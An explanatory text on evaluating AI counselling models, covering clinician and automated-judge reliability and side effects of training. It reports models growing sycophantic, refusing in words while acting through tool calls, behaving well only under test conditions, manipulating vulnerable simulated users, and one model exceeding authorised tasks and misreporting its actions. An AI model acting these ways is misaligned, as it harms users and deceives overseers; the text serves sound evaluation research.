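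Blinding is also weaker when the two models behave so differently. A psychiatrist who played the same patient twice would probably notice that one interview took 8 turns and the other 60. The transcript raters each saw about eight transcripts, some very short and some very long, and could have guessed that length separated the two systems. The team removed turn counts and standardised the formatting but could not hide the length of a conversation. Raters who noticed the difference would still not know from it which system the developers had trained, and it would bias the result only if they assumed that the longer interview came from the better model. Asking every rater to guess which system had produced each transcript would measure how well the blinding worked.

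### Did the trained model build a better relationship?

In the 127 simulated cases, the largest gain in the automated ratings was in alliance and communication, where the score rose from 0.321 to 0.827. But when psychiatrists rated the human transcripts, fostering a relationship with the patient was the only one of the 18 skills that did not improve significantly. It rose by 0.20 points (d_z = 0.12). With 60 pairs, the 95% interval for d_z runs from about −0.13 to 0.37, so a modest improvement is still possible.

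The psychiatrists who played the patients also filled in the Working Alliance Inventory, a questionnaire about the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on goals and tasks. The trained model averaged 2.45 out of 5 and the base model 2.48, but this result is inconclusive because few pairs could be compared. Many items concern therapy over several sessions, and the psychiatrists marked the entire questionnaire "not applicable" after 50 of the 120 conversations, which left only 21 pairs. By the sample-size formula given earlier, a comparison of 21 pairs can reliably detect only a d_z of about 0.6 or more.

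The trained model did score higher on a checklist of 11 communication behaviours. The same psychiatrists reported that it had shown 82.0% of the applicable behaviours, compared with 65.2% for the base model.

| Behaviour | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Built a partnership | 35.4% | 68.8% |
| Encouraged the patient to take part | 54.7% | 86.8% |
| Expressed care and commitment | 56.6% | 84.9% |
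| Built rapport | 56.4% | 76.4% |

They also rated the trained model as more empathic, at 3.39 out of 5 compared with 2.89. On a general questionnaire about the doctor's manner, the averages were 3.01 and 2.79, a difference that could be due to chance.

These results are compatible. The policy seems to have learned the behaviours on a checklist of good communication, and patients noticed. A yes-or-no item records whether an interviewer expressed care at least once, but not whether this made the patient trust the interviewer more. Schmidgall and colleagues likewise describe the gains as procedural communication and do not claim that the policy formed a therapeutic alliance.

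The trained model's alliance scores with simulated patients barely predicted its scores on the same cases with human patients (correlation 0.09), although the same automated rater gave both. For history and assessment, the correlation was 0.62. The simulator's instructions tie how much the patient discloses to the interviewer's empathy, so a well-placed empathic phrase may work more dependably on a simulated patient than on a person.

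### Patients who hide a crisis

The team also wrote 256 cases designed to make the models fail, based on a list of 21 clinical safety risks and a list of 18 relational skills. Expert panels had agreed on each list through a Delphi process, in which members rate the proposed items, see a summary of the group's ratings and then rate the revised items. Some of the simulated patients hid a suicidal crisis behind a physical complaint. Others invented symptoms to obtain a drug or became angry when the model refused a request.

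| Failure | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended a treatment unsafe for the patient | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed warning signs of acute harm | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Did not escalate an urgent case | 30.5% | 12.9% |

Training more than halved the failures to escalate, but 33 of the 256 cases (12.9%) still had one. The rate among patients who were actually in danger is probably higher, because the risk lists also cover problems that need not involve a crisis, such as attempts to extract the model's safety rules. If half of the cases involved a crisis, 33 failures would be a rate of 26%. The patients are difficult by design, so neither rate is an estimate of how often the model would fail in an ordinary clinic.

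An automated rubric counted the failures, using a judge from the same family as the one that supplied the training reward. That reward had penalised all three failures directly. The results therefore show that the safer behaviour extends to new cases, but not how much of the improvement a clinician would confirm. None of the three measures counts unnecessary escalation, so the policy could have lowered its failure rate partly by sending more patients to emergency care.

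Most of the remaining failures were omissions. A filter on the model's output can block a dangerous prescription, but it can't correct a failure to ask about suicide. In the 127 ordinary cases, the trained model still omitted at least one critical question on the checklist in 60.6% of interviews, compared with 96.9% for the base model. Schmidgall and colleagues propose clinician review and a separate program that prevents an interview from ending until the model has asked the required safety questions.

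### A judge more lenient than clinicians

Automated judges can score this kind of omission too generously. *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (Belli, Bentley and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety test that Spring Health, a mental healthcare company, developed for mental health chatbots. One language model plays a user with a set level of suicide risk, and another judges whether the chatbot detected the risk, asked about it directly, took suitable action, validated the user's feelings and kept safe boundaries.

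In an early check, 15 licensed clinicians rated a small set of these conversations, with at least three clinicians for each. The judge matched an individual clinician's rating 60% of the time on validating the user, but only 41% of the time on asking about suicide risk. Its errors were mostly in the chatbot's favour. It gave a rating of "best practice" in 162 comparisons where the clinician did too, and in another 143 where the clinician gave a neutral rating or "missed opportunity". Belli and colleagues have since revised both the rubric and the judge, so these figures describe an early version.

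Leniency of this kind can also create a ceiling that hides differences between models. Belli and colleagues note that the chatbots they tested already scored close to the top of the scale.

The clinicians disagreed with one another, which limits how closely any judge could have matched them. If one clinician chooses "best practice" and two choose "missed opportunity", a judge can match at most two of the three. Part of the gap between 60% and 100% therefore comes from the clinicians' disagreement. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), a later validation study of the same test, has a better design for comparing a judge with clinicians. Clinicians rated each conversation independently, and the researchers combined the ratings into a consensus to compare with the judge's. The researchers also compared different judge models.

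*VERA-MH* (2026) describes a version of the test that generates new conversations on every run, so developers cannot train on the exact conversations used in testing. But the code is public, so a developer could use the test's simulated users and judge for reinforcement learning. A high score after such training would come from the same judge and simulated users that the model trained with.

### How far to trust one clinician's rating

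Two other studies measured clinicians' agreement on AI counselling with the *intraclass correlation* (ICC), the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the responses rather than from differences between raters or random error. An ICC of 1 means the raters agree perfectly.

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three psychiatrists rated 360 AI responses after an extensive calibration session, and their agreement, measured by intraclass correlation, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295. The paper attributes this to principled disagreement about what makes a response appropriate, and argues that better calibration would not resolve it. The evidence for that claim is incomplete because each psychiatrist rated each response only once, so the study cannot separate stable differences of opinion from a rater's own inconsistency. The paper also acknowledges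 in its limitations that more calibration might help.

If the disagreement is principled, averaging the ratings produces a compromise between schools of thought. A policy's score could then rise or fall by several points depending on which clinicians the evaluator recruited.

*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025) covers simulated counselling in Japanese. For four of the five scores, including empathy and overall quality, the ICC for a single expert was between 0.20 and 0.26. Averaging over experts helps considerably. If one rater has an ICC of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of

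k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Between 8 and 10 experts rated each transcript, so this formula gives a reliability of 0.67 to 0.78. The paper reports higher figures for averaged ratings, 0.79 to 0.84, which correspond to averaging ratings from about 15 experts. It describes these figures as summaries of an incomplete set of ratings, not as direct estimates for the transcripts.

The fifth score, for how the counsellor handles a client's arguments against change, had an ICC of only 0.03. The experts found the simulated clients compliant and repetitive, and the clients resisted so little that there was hardly anything to rate. Raters can therefore also look unreliable because the conversations don't test the skill. The same study found that language models often gave credit for a respectful tone and quick planning when the experts saw little emotional depth. A similar tendency in Gemini 3.1 Pro could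 help explain its large gain for alliance.

Only one psychiatrist rated each transcript, so Schmidgall and colleagues could not measure agreement between raters. They report that the 18 skill ratings were highly consistent (Cronbach's alpha of 0.963), meaning that a psychiatrist who gave one skill a high mark tended to give the others high marks too. This does not show whether a second psychiatrist would have given the same transcript similar marks. The team notes that a value this high may mean that a general impression influenced every item.

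The automated rater's scores give a rough estimate of how reliable a single psychiatrist's ratings are. If two sets of ratings have unrelated errors, their correlation cannot be higher than the square root of either one's reliability. On the trained model's transcripts, the automated rater and the psychiatrists correlated at 0.58, which implies a reliability of at least 0.34. At the lower end of the confidence interval, a correlation of 0.37, that minimum falls to 0.14. The answer keys and the 90-minute calibration meeting may have made these psychiatrists more consistent than the raters in the other studies. But if the psychiatrists and the automated rater shared a bias, such as a preference for long interviews, the estimate would be too high.

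The psychiatrists who had played the patients provided the closest thing to a second human opinion. On four questions about empathy and concern for the patient, their ratings correlated at 0.50 with those of the psychiatrists who read the transcripts and at 0.50 with those of the automated rater. For the difference between the two models, the correlations were 0.45 with the transcript readers and 0.29 with the automated rater. The intervals overlap, but the transcript readers may have been better than the automated rater at detecting which interviewer the patient had preferred.

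Random differences between raters don't bias the average gain, since each model was equally likely to get a strict rater, but they make it less precise and make a single pair's result unreliable. An evaluator with a fixed number of ratings will usually estimate the average gain best by spreading them over more cases. Sending a few dozen transcripts to a second rater would still be worthwhile, because it would show whether an automated judge agrees with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other.

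## Changes in behaviour that no grader was looking for

The rubric that missed false claims about medication was an invented example, but researchers have found similar side effects in real models, often in behaviour the usual tests did not cover. Chen and colleagues scored persistence as one of two qualities, so they noticed that their motivational interviewers had become less persistent.

### Warmer models made more mistakes

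In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a friendlier style makes language models less accurate. They took 1,617 real conversations between people and ChatGPT and instructed GPT-4o to rewrite the chatbot's 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the facts unchanged. They then fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies: two Llama models, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o. Human raters confirmed that the fine-tuned models sounded warmer.

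The team then asked the models questions with known answers, 500 from each of three collections and 125 from a fourth. GPT-4o marked the models' answers, and the team checked a sample of its marks against human annotations.

| Questions | Rise in error rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Medicine (MedQA) | 8.6 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 8.4 |
| Conspiracy theories (Disinfo) | 5.4 |
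| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 4.9 |

The original models had error rates of 4% to 35%, and a regression across all the questions estimated an average rise of 7.4 points. The paper's abstract reports 10 to 30 points, which overstates the typical effect on a plain question.

The gap between the warm and original models was 6.8 points on questions with no suggested answer and no emotion. It grew to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, as a counselling client might, and to 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. The increase with wrong answers suggests that the warm models were more *sycophantic*, meaning that they more often affirmed what the user believed whether or not it was true. Only about 4 of the 11 points reflect this extra agreement, and the warm models would probably have made the remaining mistakes anyway.

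Standard capability tests showed almost none of this. The warm models did about as well as the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of broad knowledge, and on the maths problems of GSM8K, except that the smallest Llama lost 8.6 points on MMLU. They also refused harmful requests about as often as before. A developer who ran only these tests on the four larger models would have concluded that the training had changed only their style. It is unclear why the tests gave different results. Errors rose even on plain trivia questions, where the model has nobody to reassure, so the lack of room for reassurance in a multiple-choice question might not explain the difference.

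Fine-tuning of any kind can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, terse style. The changes in those models' error rates ranged from a rise of 3 points to a fall of 13. An earlier version of the paper, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher's *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), explains that GPT-4o produced the cold replies by removing the warmth from the warm ones. Any factual mistakes GPT-4o had introduced while adding warmth would probably have remained in the cold replies, so they are unlikely to have caused the warm models' errors. Answer length also explains little of the warm models' rise in errors, which was still 7.0 points after adjusting for their shorter answers.

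Instructing the original models to be warm, with no training, also reduced accuracy, though the drop was smaller and less consistent. The experiments used supervised fine-tuning on general conversations, so they do not show how much accuracy a model would lose if reinforcement learning rewarded it for empathy. A developer could also reward accuracy, or train on examples of warm disagreement, such as the skilled therapists' replies that Ibrahim and colleagues suggest.

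### Safe in conversation, unsafe with tools

Many safety tests check whether a model refuses harmful requests in conversation. A model that can also send messages, book appointments or change records might refuse in words and still carry out the action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found that all six models they tested sometimes did this. Even when the system prompt stressed safety, the models refused a request in text but carried it out through tool calls in 219 cases. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026), which used 2,304 prompts, reports that a model's refusal rate in chat poorly predicted the safety of its tool calls. In the worst case, the model made unsafe tool calls for 66% of the requests it had refused in chat.

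These two studies did not compare models before and after training, so they cannot show that training caused the gap. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) offers stronger evidence. Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called *emergent misalignment*. In one experiment, a GPT-4.1 model with this problem was trained further on 10,000 examples of helpful, honest and harmless replies. It then gave no misaligned answers to the standard test questions, but it gave many when a system prompt about coding was added. The extra training had apparently taught the model to behave well under test conditions without fixing the problem in other settings.

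A side effect can also be limited to one subject. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that behaved worse on a subject after fine-tuning on well-behaved examples from it. A small Llama model trained on privacy examples gave misaligned answers to 31.2% of the privacy test questions, compared with 13% for the same model trained on safety examples. Most other subjects showed no substantial change, so a general alignment test with only a few privacy questions could easily miss the effect.

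A safety test for a counselling model should use the counselling system prompt and any tools the model will have in practice. If the model can write to a clinic's records, the evaluator should check what it wrote there as well as what it told the client.

### Rewarding a model for users' approval

Some developers base part of the training reward on users' thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of replies. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, they had the model talk with simulated users, then trained it on feedback that a language model gave on the users' behalf.

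In the team's *therapy-talk* setting, a user tells a chatbot therapist about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and the policy writes one reply. When every simulated user approved of encouragement, the policy learned to give it within a few rounds. The team then made only 2% of the users easy to influence, with backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. The policy learned to recognise these users and encourage their harmful plans, while still giving the other 98% suitable advice.

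A change of this kind barely affects an average score. If replies to most users score 4.5 out of 5 and replies to the 2% who are vulnerable score 1.0, the overall average is 4.43. A test with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13% chance of including no vulnerable users, and reducing that chance to 5% would take 149 users. Even then, the evaluator might have only one bad transcript and dismiss it as an oddity.

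Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxic language also failed to detect the harmful behaviour. The policy trained with 2% vulnerable users scored the same as the original model, probably because the benchmark prompts did not contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies. Even policies trained only with easily influenced users often showed no change on these benchmarks.

Two attempts to prevent the problem made it harder to detect. When Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety data into the training, benchmark scores improved but harmful replies in therapy-talk barely decreased. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. In a ticket-booking task, this stopped the policy from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but the policy learned to talk users out of booking instead. Language models could recognise the harmful therapy replies,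 so the benchmarks missed them more because they lacked clients who would elicit them than because they lacked a capable judge.

The team designed the feedback to be exploitable and simulated all the users. The experiments show that rewarding small models from 2024 for user approval can produce targeted harm, but not how often this happens with real users.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case from a deployed product is OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, released to ChatGPT users on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it on 28 April. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is OpenAI's account of what its checks had indicated before the release.

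Results generally looked good on the *offline tests*, which run the model on fixed sets of prompts and include tests of its behaviour. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although it had researchers working on related problems.

The user trials also looked good. OpenAI gave the new model to a small number of users and compared their ratings, choices and usage with those of other users, and the users with the new model seemed to like it. But the update had added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the trials counted the same kind of clicks. So although the conversations were new, the trials still used a measure close to the reward.

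The *expert testers*, employees who spend time talking with each new model, gave the only warning. Some reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were mostly concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly identified sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because the users in the trials had liked it, and later described that decision as "the wrong call".

One correct warning from the testers does not show that such warnings are usually reliable, and OpenAI does not report how often testers have had similar doubts about updates that turned out well. Its account also gives no figures for any of the checks. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. If that is right, testing each change separately could not have revealed the problem. In a statement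 published on 29 April and quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI also blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

OpenAI then promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over problems with honesty, reliability or personality, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the user trials looked good. It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some volunteers try certain models before release.

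In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because internal tests found that the model exceeded its authorised tasks and misreported its actions (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, so this improvement may be related to the misbehaviour.

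### A habit that spread beyond its reward

Some harmless side effects show clearly how a reward can change behaviour elsewhere. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how ChatGPT began to mention goblins and gremlins in its metaphors. After the release of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" rose by 175%. A breakdown by user setting pointed to the optional "Nerdy" personality as the source. Replies written with it were 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the uses of "goblin", a rate per reply about 78 times as high as in all other replies.

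OpenAI then compared training outputs for the same tasks with and without mentions of the creatures. In 76.2% of the datasets, the reward for the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to outputs that mentioned them. That reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, yet during training the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when it did not have those instructions. Later training on the model's own outputs may have spread the habit further.

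Counting one word was enough to track the change, but someone first had to know which word to count. The first investigation began with complaints that the model was overfamiliar, and it covered goblins only because a safety researcher had come across a few mentions of them and asked for them to be included.

### Looking for side effects

An evaluator can begin with tasks that are unrelated to the trained behaviour and have answer keys, so that the results do not depend on a judge's taste. The base model and the trained model should answer the same questions, phrased plainly and in the words of a distressed client. Suppose that, of 500 medical answers, 60 change from right to wrong after training and 25 change from wrong to right. Accuracy has fallen by 35 answers, or 7 percentage points. If training had made no difference, changes in either direction would be equally likely, and a split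 at least as uneven as 60 to 25 would occur only about twice in 10,000 tests. This comparison is McNemar's test, which Ibrahim and colleagues also used.

An evaluation that finds no significant loss of accuracy may still have missed one. If the same 85 answers had changed but split almost evenly between new errors and corrections, the 95% confidence interval for the change in error rate would still extend about 3.6 percentage points either side of zero. The evaluator would need about 1,630 questions to rule out a rise of more than 2 points.

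Results from other models are a poor substitute for these tests. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on tasks that were not necessarily harmful tended to make models riskier in many categories, but some models became safer on copyright. In many categories, models fine-tuned from the same source differed from each other by more than the average change.

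*Subgroups* need enough clients of their own. If 2% of clients are highly dependent on the counsellor, a random sample of 100 will include only about two, so an evaluator studying how the policy treats them should write 100 such clients and report their results separately. If clients are split equally between two groups, detecting a difference in their gains takes four times as many clients as detecting an overall gain of the same size, because the standard error of the difference is twice that of the overall average. By the earlier formula, detecting a d_z of 0.3 takes 88 clients for an overall effect but about 350 for a difference between two groups.

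Tests chosen in advance cannot find a habit that nobody anticipated. For that, an evaluator can compare *open-ended samples* from before and after training:

1. Give both models the same varied prompts, including some that have nothing to do with counselling.
2. Mix the replies, hide which model wrote each one, and ask readers to describe any patterns they notice. A program can also list the words and phrases whose frequency differs most between the two models.
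3. Turn each suspected change into something countable, such as the share of replies that praise the user's plan.
4. Measure it on new prompts.

The first two steps only generate suspicions. Readers who look through hundreds of replies will find some pattern even if the models are identical, so the measurement has to use prompts the readers have not seen.

Evaluators should also record their predictions before reading the trained model's replies. A useful prediction names the behaviour, the direction of the change, the test and the smallest change that would matter. For example, a developer who rewards empathy might predict that errors on medical questions from sad users will rise by more than 2 points. Without a written prediction, an evaluator who finds a rise in one of twenty subgroups can easily come to believe that subgroup was the one that mattered all along.

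### The problem of false alarms

A sceptic can object that anyone who searches long enough will find a side effect. Training changes a model in many ways, most of which do not matter. Even if nothing had changed, 100 independent tests at the 5% significance level would produce five false alarms on average. A developer who investigated every alarm might never release a model, or might start to ignore alarms altogether.

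Correcting for the number of tests removes much of this problem. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with ten tests and a 5% level, a result must have a p-value of 0.005 or less. But a test with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the 5% level has only about a 50% chance at the 0.5% level.

Ibrahim and colleagues used the less strict Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false alarms among the results it accepts. The evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with its rank divided by the number of tests, multiplied by 0.05. In this invented example with ten tests, the other five p-values are all above 0.05:

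| Rank | p-value | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.014 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.035 | 0.025 |

The fourth result is the last one below its threshold, so the procedure counts the first four as significant, even though the second is above its own threshold. Bonferroni would count only the first as significant, and all five would count with no correction.

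Every correction makes real effects harder to detect, so the list of planned tests should be short and reserved for changes that would affect the decision to release. The open-ended search can remain broad if its findings are tested again on new items. A chance result has a 2.5% probability of being significant again in the same direction. If a search produced five chance findings, the probability that at least one would pass the second test is about 12%.

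A vague warning that a model feels slightly off, like the one from OpenAI's testers, is too weak to justify cancelling a release, but it can justify a delay of a few days. In that time, testers can say which replies bothered them, and the evaluator can write 200 new prompts in which a user proposes a bad plan and count how often each model endorses it. If the warning was a false alarm, the developer has only run one extra test. If the warning concerns something severe, such as encouraging self-harm, the developer should hold the release until the test results are in.

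Testing on new items can confirm that a particular trained model has changed, but not that the training method caused the change. A second run with the same data and a different random seed may not produce the same habit. A developer deciding whether to release one model needs only the test on new items. Showing that empathy training makes models less accurate requires several training runs and a comparison, such as the cold-style models, that separates the effect of warmth from the effect of fine-tuning in general.
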